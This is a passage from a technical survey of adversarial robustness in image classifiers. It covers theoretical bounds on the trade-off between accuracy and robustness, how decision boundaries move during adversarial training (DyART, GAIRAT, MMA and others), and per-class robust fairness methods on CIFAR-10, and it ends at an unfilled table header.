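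The bound holds even when the distribution is known, so more data cannot remove it. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained networks. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but with more images the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with a very weak relation to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training did.

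*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its own definition, the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. Its version has one weak feature, with η = 3 and $p=0.9$. Moving this feature from 3 to −3 makes the minus class far more probable, whatever the value of the reliable feature. A classifier that then predicts minus is choosing the more probable class, but the standard measure counts this as an error because the example began as a plus. The bound still holds, but such a large budget may not be reasonable for this distribution.

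Yang and colleagues also reject the conclusion for image classification, because they measured a separation between classes. The bound concerns a different kind of data, since it assumes normal distributions, under which every input can come from either class.

### When a simple model causes the conflict

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives another explanation for the trade-off in practice. He assumes that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to recognize images robustly, and shows that accuracy and robustness can still conflict when the set of models is restricted.

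In his first example, each of $n$ features equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. With 40,000 features, their sum has mean 800$y$ and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign almost always matches $y$. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by up to 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign.

Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes the attack, so a classifier that sums the rounded features is equally accurate with and without the attacker. Different inputs lie 2 apart in ℓ∞, so their balls do not overlap at this budget, and a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy.

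A linear classifier cannot round. If it uses one feature, its clean and robust accuracy are both 51%. If it adds up three, clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but the answer is robust only when all three features are right, which happens 13% of the time. Nakkiran proves that this continues for larger sums. For classifiers that add up any chosen set of features, there is a constant γ, the same for every $n$, such that

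$$\text{error under attack}+(\text{clean error})^\gamma\ge1.$$

As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100%. This limit comes from the model, as it does in the example of the straight line and the three points in a plane.

Rounding adds very little computation, so Nakkiran constructed a second example in which robustness requires far more. Most of the input is a string of random bits, and the label is a function of these bits that takes exponential time to compute. One extra feature also indicates the label, because its value differs by ε between the classes. An ordinary classifier can read this feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits. Such functions are unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran notes, but the label could still be too hard for networks of a particular size to compute.

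These examples show that a trade-off in trained networks does not have to come from the data. They do not refute the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because that bound holds for every classifier, including one that rounds.

### How far the best boundary moves

For small budgets, the clean accuracy lost to robustness depends on how far the boundary must move from the Bayes boundary. In the example where 90% of inputs belong to the plus class, the formula gives a shift of $1.10\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.5, the boundary shifts by 1.10 and clean accuracy falls by about 1.9 points. At ε = 0.1, it shifts by only 0.12 and accuracy falls by about 0.05 points. The loss shrinks faster than the shift because both classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so changing the predicted class there barely lowers accuracy.

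Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a similar limit for a broad range of two-class distributions. They compare the region where the Bayes classifier answers "plus" with the corresponding region of the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy at ε. Their measure is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region, within a bounded part of the input space. It is at most

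$$C_0\sqrt\varepsilon\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\qquad C_1\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The constants depend on the distribution, the norm, the number of dimensions and the part of the space considered. The proof requires these conditions:

- The probability density of each class is continuous, and near the Bayes boundary it does not change too abruptly.
- At least one class is possible at every input.
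- Near the Bayes boundary, one class's advantage over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.
- The Bayes boundary has no cusps or other irregularities sharper than an ordinary corner. For the stronger bound, it must be smooth in a sense that depends on the norm.

Corners move further because cutting one off makes the boundary shorter. For small $\varepsilon$, the error under attack is roughly the clean error plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies along it. Rounding a corner at scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the error under attack by about $\varepsilon r$. It also gives the wrong answer on an area of about $r^2$, where one class's advantage is about $r$, so the clean error rises by about $r^3$. The two effects balance at $r\approx\sqrt\varepsilon$. By a similar calculation,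 a disc of radius 1 shrinks to a radius of about $1-\varepsilon$. Morris and colleagues use such examples to argue that neither rate can be improved, though the calculations are heuristic and compare only certain shapes.

The new rates do not weaken as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a large advance over an earlier bound by Morris and Murray of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that expression is 0.999, barely below its value of 1 at a budget of 1. But the constant in the new smooth bound can still grow in proportion to $d$. If the rest of the constant were 1, the bound for CIFAR-10 at the same budget would be about 96, though each pixel value runs only from 0 to 1.

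The same limits apply to a classifier trained on a finite sample if the sample is large enough. This version of the result also assumes that the data fills a bounded region in which both classes are possible everywhere. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound requires about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, and the stronger bound requires slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, these are $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the smaller number has more than 6,900 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images.

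Morris and colleagues present their result as complementary to work on simple models, in which they include the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, although that bound covers all classifiers. The two results are instead compatible because the reliable feature in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution takes only two values, so it has no continuous density and Morris and colleagues' theorem does not apply.

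Where the theorem applies, the boundary can still move, but only by a limited amount. In the Gaussian example, the most robust threshold differs from the Bayes threshold at every positive ε. A small shift also does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because inputs within ε of the boundary remain vulnerable.

### Small error regions in high dimensions

So far, the most robust classifier has differed from the most accurate one. In some high-dimensional distributions, one classifier can be best at both, but even a small clean error makes most points vulnerable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. A spherical boundary of radius 1.15 classifies every point correctly with a robust radius of 0.15.

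Now suppose that a classifier gets some of the inner sphere wrong. Its errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they all lie in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, however, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with only 1% of the surface starts at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from an error. In general, if the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is $p$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

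$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.14. At one error in a million, it is 0.21. For an average distance of 0.15, the error rate must be below about 0.04%.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors in 20 million random test points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The ideal boundary is closer, at 0.15, but it lies between the spheres, where no data occurs. The errors are on the inner sphere, so their correct label is certain. For 60 more networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the theoretical limit whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate.

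Accuracy and robustness do not conflict on this distribution. A network with a design suited to spheres learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. Trained on a million examples, a network of the same design made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was wrong along most of its 500 axes. A lower error rate allows more robustness here, but the gain is large only when the error rate is extremely low.

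Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extend the argument to other distributions on a sphere or cube. On the sphere, they consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. Let $V$ be the class's highest density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. A random point of this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a distance ε along the surface, with probability at least

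$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This is again because almost all of the surface lies close to any region that covers at least half of it. In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.2, the formula gives 99.997% for a class spread evenly over the sphere ($V=1$) and 97% for $V=1{,}000$. Above $V\approx34{,}500$, the result is negative and provides no guarantee. In 500 dimensions, a class spread evenly over everything within about 80 degrees of a pole is already concentrated enough to reach this value of $V$, even though it is not tightly packed.

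The version for the cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, depends on density in the same way. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the simple form of its bound is negative even for a class spread evenly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn this dependence into a condition for robustness. They prove that if a classifier in $n$ dimensions has an error of at most δ under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The robust points lie more than ε from the region's boundary, and in high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer removes almost all of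 the volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.9 in 500 dimensions leaves about $10^{-23}$ of its volume.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then there is a classifier with an error of at most δ + γ under attack. The same distance, 2ε, defines a conflicting pair, so the condition allows only a small share of conflicts.

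One of their examples is on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues studied. The first class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a point $P$, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class rises without limit towards $P$, so $V$ is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for that class. Yet a boundary at distance 0.3 from $P$ gives every point of the first class a radius of at least 0.2. Only points of the second class within 0.5 of $P$ have a smaller radius, and in 500 dimensions these are extremely rare.

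Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated, because people recognize them robustly and certified classifiers achieve useful accuracy on them. This inference is plausible but indirect, and they note that high robust accuracy can also come from unequal class sizes. If 95% of images are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" has 95% robust accuracy even if the images are not very concentrated. Their theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to find it, though they construct one for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. In tests on MNIST, this classifier certified some perturbations that randomized smoothing could not, while randomized smoothing had other strengths.

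## One step of adversarial training: which images the boundary approaches

Even when a robust classifier exists, training has to find it through many small updates to the network's weights. All images share these weights, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. Xu and colleagues measured this effect for individual images during adversarial training.

### The speed of the boundary

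They define the boundary's speed at a correctly classified image $x$ as the rate at which the image's robust radius changes during training:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{d}{dt}R(x,t).$$

A positive speed means that the radius is growing, and a negative speed means that it is shrinking. To calculate the speed, let $\phi(x,\theta)$ be the correct class's lead in score over the strongest other class, when the network has weights θ. The lead is positive where the network is right and zero on the boundary. If $\hat x$ is the boundary point closest to $x$, then

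$$s(x,t)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}.$$

The factor $\theta'(t)$ describes how training is changing the weights. The numerator is the rate at which this change raises the correct class's lead at $\hat x$. If it is positive, the update puts $\hat x$ on the correct side, and the boundary moves outwards. The denominator is the steepness of the lead around $\hat x$. The steeper the lead, the less a given rise in it moves the boundary. The steepness is the ordinary length of the gradient for an ℓ2 radius ($q=2$) and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an ℓ∞ radius ($q=1$).

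The formula holds because the lead at the closest boundary point is always zero. If a change in the weights raises the lead at that point, the boundary moves outwards to where the lead is zero again, a distance equal to the rise divided by the slope.

For example, take the linear classifier with score $3x_1+4x_2-5$, which gives the plus point at (3, 4) an ℓ2 radius of 4 and a minus point at (0, 0) a radius of 1. Suppose training raises the constant from −5 at a rate of 1. The plus class's lead rises at the same rate and the slope is 5, so the boundary's speed at the plus point is 0.2. The minus class's lead falls at that rate, so the speed at the minus point is −0.2. When the constant reaches −4, the radii are 4.2 and 0.8. The points are 5 apart and their radii already added to 5, so one radius could grow only if the other shrank.

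### One update on two networks

Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten-step PGD. They started from two partly trained networks. One had received only ordinary training and had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other had received adversarial training and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. They gave each network a single update of adversarial training on one batch of images, then calculated the radius and speed for the correctly classified images in that batch.

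Among images with a radius below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed in the first network and 29.4% in the second. The boundary was approaching these images even though the update was based on them.

This can happen partly because the update averages over the batch. Another reason is that adversarial training uses the perturbed copy that PGD finds, which is usually not the closest boundary point. Raising the correct class's lead at that copy does not necessarily raise it at the closest boundary point.

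Unlike in the linear example, the data does not make this exchange necessary. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in CIFAR-10's training set and found them large enough for every image to have a radius of 8/255, so the cause must lie in the network or the training method.

The two percentages include images with even the slightest negative speed, so they do not measure how much radius the images lost. They also describe only the instant of the update. In a longer experiment, Xu and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable images with negative speed declined during training but never reached zero. An image that loses radius in one step may regain it in the next, so identifying sacrificed points would require following each image's radius until training ends.

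The search for the closest boundary point is also approximate. Xu and colleagues used the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. With 100 iterations, the attack found points that passed their quality checks for about 85% of the correctly classified images, and they left out the rest. Even when a point passes, a nearer part of the boundary could lie in another direction and be moving the opposite way.

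### A cost that favours small radii

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), trains on the radii directly. It gives each correctly classified image a cost that depends on its radius $R$:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R<r_0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Below the cut-off $r_0$, the cost decreases as the radius grows, but more and more slowly because it is convex. The same increase in radius therefore lowers the cost most for the points with the smallest radii.

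Suppose two points of different classes lie at 0 and 1 on a line, with the boundary at 0.3. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.7. With α = 3 and no cut-off, their total loss is 0.176. Moving the boundary to 0.4 increases the smaller radius and lowers the total to 0.155, while moving it to 0.2 raises the total to 0.213. With a linear loss such as $1-R$, the total would be 1 in all three cases, so training would not favor one boundary over another.

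Convexity does not guarantee that the weakest points gain, because training still lowers only the total cost.

Finding the exact closest boundary point for every image would be too slow, because each iteration of the search needs a separate calculation for every other class. DyART replaces the strongest other class's score with a smooth combination of all the other classes' scores, which requires only one calculation per iteration. The resulting "soft" boundary is never further from the image than the real one, so increasing the distance to it also raises a lower bound on the robust radius. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, one training step still took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for standard adversarial training.

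DyART reduced the conflict between images in the single-update experiment. In the network with only ordinary training, 15.3% of the images with a radius below 4/255 had a negative speed under DyART, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training on the same batch.

The table below shows accuracies after full training on CIFAR-10, using a larger network and AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to images near the boundary, while MMA gives each image its own perturbation budget. The last row uses a constant slope instead of a convex loss.

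| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 50.1% | 17.0% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.6% | 54.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.1% | 54.8% | 21.6% |

At 8/255, DyART is 1.5 points more robust than standard adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. It is only 0.4 points more robust than TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher.

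Convexity does not seem to explain these gains, because DyART is just as robust at 8/255 without it. The radii are so small that, with α = 3, an image with a radius of 2/255 counts only about 5% more than one with a radius of 6/255. The cut-off may matter more, because it stops training from enlarging radii that already exceed 16/255. Increasing α to 8, which strengthens the preference for small radii, raised clean accuracy to 86.4% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 53.9%.

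More data had a much larger effect. With ten million additional images from a generative model, DyART reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 63.9% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### More weight near the boundary

DyART is part of a wider dispute about how to treat images near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still open.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT, argues for giving these vulnerable images more weight because a network's capacity is limited. Large networks easily fit all their clean training images, but in the paper's tests they rarely reached zero error on the adversarial versions within 100 passes through the data. As training progresses, more images become difficult to attack. If all images have equal weight, the ones that are difficult to attack can take up capacity needed to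 fit the vulnerable ones.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps, κ out of a maximum of $K$, at which the network still gives the correct answer. One of its weight formulas is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\bigl(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2},$$

where λ controls how many images get a high weight. With λ = 0 and $K=10$, an image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1. An image with κ = 5 has a weight of 0.5, and one that stays correct throughout has a weight of only 0.00005. The method therefore almost ignores the images that are hardest to attack.

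GAIRAT's advantage over standard adversarial training depends on the attack used to test it. On CIFAR-10, its reported robust accuracy was 53.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) lowered GAIRAT's figure to 43.9% by multiplying the network's scores by ten while constructing the attack. This changes the gradients that PGD follows but not which class has the highest score. The same change made the attack less effective against standard adversarial training. In Xu and colleagues' comparison under AutoAttack, GAIRAT's robust accuracy was 15 points lower than that of standard adversarial training.

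*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the scaling factor increased. It points out that researchers designed many earlier methods to withstand PGD because AutoAttack was still relatively new.

The distance estimate is another weakness, because both the number of PGD steps and the lead in score that MAIL uses instead are only rough guides to the robust radius.

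### Smaller budgets and smaller margins

Other methods require less robustness near the boundary. MMA, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the classifier on the boundary point closest to each correctly classified image, up to a maximum distance. The perturbation is therefore smaller for images nearer the boundary. The aim is to increase the average radius without imposing the same budget on every image.

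Wang, Ye and colleagues compared twelve methods on CIFAR-10, using results mostly from earlier papers. MMA had the highest clean accuracy, 85.5%, but the lowest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 37.2%. Xu and colleagues criticize MMA for trying to increase the average radius without prioritizing vulnerable images. This is unlikely to be the main problem, because DyART with α = 0 weights every radius below the cut-off equally, yet its robust accuracy is more than ten points higher than MMA's. Their other criticism may matter more, which is that MMA treats the slope factor in the radius's gradient as a constant, so its updates do not follow the true gradient.

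Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue that adversarial training moves the boundary further than necessary in the directions that attacks use, and that this excess margin lowers clean accuracy. Their method adds artificial "helper" examples to training to reduce the excess margin. In results that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected, the method reached 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their own run of standard adversarial training reached 56.6% and 25.0%. The comparison is rough because the training conditions differed, but it suggests that the method gains clean accuracy and loses some robustness. Reducing excess margin could also shrink some radii without lowering robust accuracy at 8/255.

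### Leaving out the hard images

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, remove hard images from training. Their method, EasyCore, measures how much small changes to each image's pixels affect its loss, averages this over the course of training, and keeps the images with the lowest averages. These easy images tend to be typical of their class and far from the boundary. Ramesh and colleagues argue that hard images make the boundary more curved, which reduces robustness around the easy ones.

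The table compares the easiest 60% of the images with a random 60%. The budgets differ because a network without adversarial training has almost no robustness at 8/255.

| Data set and training | Budget | Random images: clean / robust accuracy | Easy images: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 93.3% / 49.5% | 89.6% / 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.8/255 | 73.8% / 24.5% | 72.0% / 31.9% |
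| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 78.1% / 46.3% | 79.5% / 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 8/255 | 47.5% / 22.4% | 50.3% / 25.5% |

Ordinary training on the easy images gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness increased most for the easier images, in both the training and test sets. The perturbation budget in these tests was less than one step on the usual pixel scale.

With TRADES, the easy images improved both accuracies compared with random images. This shows only that they are the better choice when training has to use a subset, because Ramesh and colleagues did not report a TRADES network trained on all the images. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained the same type of network with TRADES on all of CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.9% under PGD with 100 steps. Ramesh and colleagues got a robust accuracy of 48.0% with only 20 steps,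 a weaker attack that should give a higher figure. The training conditions differed, but the comparison gives no sign that discarding the hard images is better than keeping them.

### Changing only the closest images

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested more directly how much images near the boundary matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary images as those that the network classified correctly but an attack could make it misclassify with a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. They then reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary images or for the other correctly classified images.

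For the boundary images, the reduction had little effect on the network's final robustness, and a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. For the other images, the reduction severely lowered robustness. This is evidence against the idea that the images closest to the boundary matter most for learning robustness.

However, the result applies only to images with a radius below about 0.8/255. If there are few such images, changing how training treats them cannot affect overall accuracy much. Xu and colleagues counted every image with a radius below 8/255 as vulnerable, and most of that range falls into Wang, Ye and colleagues' other group, for which full perturbations were essential.

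## Which classes lose under adversarial training

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way can be robust on two in three automobiles but only one in six cats, even though the training set has the same number of each. Researchers call the goal of closing such gaps "robust fairness".

### Accuracy by class

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. The accuracies in the table are converted from the paper's error rates. The attack is PGD with 20 steps, which reduced the normally trained network's accuracy to zero in every class.

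| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |
| Airplane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
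| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Average | 94.2% | 83.8% | 44.7% |

Every class lost clean accuracy, but birds, cats, deer and dogs account for 69% of the total loss. The gap between automobiles and cats grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points on clean images, and under attack it was 48.4 points. (The paper's figures for cats differ by up to two points between its text and its tables.)

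Clean accuracy before adversarial training only roughly predicts which classes will do badly after it. The ordinary network was almost as accurate on deer as on horses, but the adversarially trained one was robust on half as many deer as horses. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) shows how this can happen with a toy data set of three classes, where a classifier has similar accuracy on all three but one class lies much closer to the decision boundary.

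In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different network, ResNet-56. After ordinary training, clean accuracy averaged 92.9%, and the worst class was about 9 points lower. After adversarial training, clean accuracy averaged 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points lower. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy averaged 48.8%, and the worst class was more than 30 points lower.

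### Why cats do worse than automobiles

The usual explanation is that cats resemble several other classes. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) projected an ordinary network's internal features for CIFAR-10's test images onto a plane. Cats lay near dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks. An adversarially trained network under attack also confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with each other most often. A class with close neighbours on several sides is like the middle class in Dobriban and colleagues' three-class example, where the most robust classifier never predicted the middle class.

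Benz and colleagues found that when networks confuse two classes, they tend to misclassify each as the other about equally often. On CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form twenty groups, networks often confused different kinds of people but hardly ever classified a person as a reptile.

This evidence is partly circular, because both the features and the confusions come from trained networks. Projections onto a plane also distort distances, as Zhi and colleagues acknowledge. Images that are close in a network's features may not be close in pixels. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that training images of different classes, including cats and dogs, are far enough apart to allow a radius of 8/255 around each image. Resemblance can explain why cats lose the most when a network isn't robust within that radius, but it doesn't show that any class has to lose.

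The order of the classes by accuracy seems to come from the data. Benz and colleagues compared the class accuracies of different network designs on CIFAR-10, and every pair of designs scored above 0.93 on a similarity measure whose maximum is 1. Changing the optimizer or its settings made even less difference. But the size of the gap between classes depends heavily on the training method, since adversarial training roughly tripled it. Network size matters too. Clean accuracy on cats was 75.4% in a larger network that Xu, Liu and colleagues trained adversarially, compared with 65.2% in a smaller one.

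### The easy class and the hard class

Xu, Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical model in which robust training widens the gap between two classes. The classes are equally common and follow normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, centred on $(\eta,\dots,\eta)$ for plus and $(-\eta,\dots,-\eta)$ for minus. The plus class is harder to classify because its standard deviation is $K\sigma$, with $K>1$, while that of the minus class is $\sigma$. The classifier must be linear, and the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\eta$.

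The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts plus if the sum is above $-g(\eta)$, where

$$g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}.$$

An attacker can shift both centres towards each other by ε in every coordinate, so the most robust linear classifier uses the threshold $-g(\eta-\varepsilon)$ instead of $-g(\eta)$. Since $g$ increases with η, the threshold moves towards the plus class, which raises the hard class's clean error and lowers the easy class's.

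For example, let $d=1$, η = 2, σ = 1, $K=2$ and ε = 1. The threshold moves from −0.34 to 0.24.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy, easy class | Clean accuracy, hard class | Robust accuracy, easy class | Robust accuracy, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (best without an attacker) | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| 0.24 (best under attack) | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% |

Average robust accuracy rises from 74.7% to 77.0%, but the hard class's robust accuracy falls by ten percentage points. At the original threshold, the farthest points the attacker can push across are minus points at −1.34 and plus points at 0.66. The minus class is more compact, so its points at −1.34 are twice as dense as the plus points at 0.66, and moving the boundary to the right protects more minus points than it exposes plus points. The rare class in the earlier Gaussian example did worse for a similar reason.

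In real networks, even automobiles lose clean accuracy. To account for this, Xu, Liu and colleagues add many weak features that an attacker can reverse, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. A robust classifier has to do without these features, so it loses accuracy on both classes, and more on the hard one.

The model fits CIFAR-10 only loosely. A class is hard in the model because it is spread out, and with only two classes, the model cannot represent a cat class that has dogs on one side and deer on another. Restricting the model to linear classifiers makes almost no difference in the one-dimensional example, but in thousands of dimensions the difference in spread is a strong clue to a point's class. With σ = 1 and $K=2$, the average squared distance per coordinate from the minus centre is about 1 for minus points and more than 4 for plus points. A spherical boundary could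 therefore separate almost all of the clean data and, at small budgets, almost all of the attacked data too. Xu, Liu and colleagues did see the boundary move towards the hard class in a small nonlinear network, but only on two-dimensional data.

### Weights, budgets and labels for each class

The simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight in training. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues added 0.05 to the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the others. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average over all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost about 10 points on average.

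Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues, also changes the budgets. It starts from an adversarially trained network and regularly measures two errors for each class on held-out images. The clean error is the share that the network gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attack can flip. If either error for a class exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, FRL raises the class's weight, enlarges its training budget up to 16/255, or does both. Raising only the weight on deer's boundary error reduced that error but increased deer's clean error. Enlarging deer's budget reduced the boundary error without increasing the clean error.

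With both changes, the robust accuracy of the worst class rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and the average rose from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On the larger network, the worst class gained 11.7 points but average robust accuracy fell by 1.0, so the improvement in the average may not carry over to other networks.

Worst-class training minimizes the loss of whichever class currently has the highest loss. WAT, one such method, treats training as a game in which an opponent keeps shifting weight towards the classes with the highest losses.

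Zhi and colleagues use a milder version, called CODAT. If $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack, their method minimizes

$$\operatorname{mean}(R_k)+\sqrt{\eta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_k)},$$

where η now controls how strongly training penalizes differences between classes. This amounts to giving each of $K$ classes the weight

$$p_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}}\,\bigl(R_k-\operatorname{mean}(R)\bigr)\right).$$

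If four classes have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and η = 0.3, the class with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.49 and the others get 0.17 each. In the paper's tests, increasing η steadily lowered average robust accuracy, while accuracy on the worst class first rose and then fell.

The formula can also give a class a negative weight, which would push training to make the network worse at that class. With η = 0.8, the paper's setting for a larger network, any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight. In the table of CIFAR-10 accuracies above, the error for automobiles under attack is 1.35 standard deviations below the mean. If the losses followed the same pattern, CODAT would give automobiles a negative weight.

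DAFA, or distance-aware fair adversarial training, sets weights and budgets so that robustness moves between similar classes, for example from dogs to cats. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare DAFA with their own method, ABSLD, which changes the labels instead. A soft label gives some probability to the wrong classes, so the target for a cat image might be 80% cat, with the other 20% divided among the rest. In a first experiment, they used sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% for cats and from 30.9% to 39.1% for deer. The average over all ten classes rose by 0.24 points, so the other eight lost an average of about 1.5 points.

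In the full method, a larger robust network (the teacher) supplies the soft labels. ABSLD sharpens the teacher's labels for classes on which the smaller network performs badly and softens them for the rest.

### What the other nine classes pay

Two papers tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column is the average robust accuracy over all classes except the worst, calculated from the published figures. CFA also adjusts the training settings for each class. RSLAD learns from a larger teacher but does not balance the classes, so it is the best baseline for ABSLD.

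| Tested by | Method | Clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
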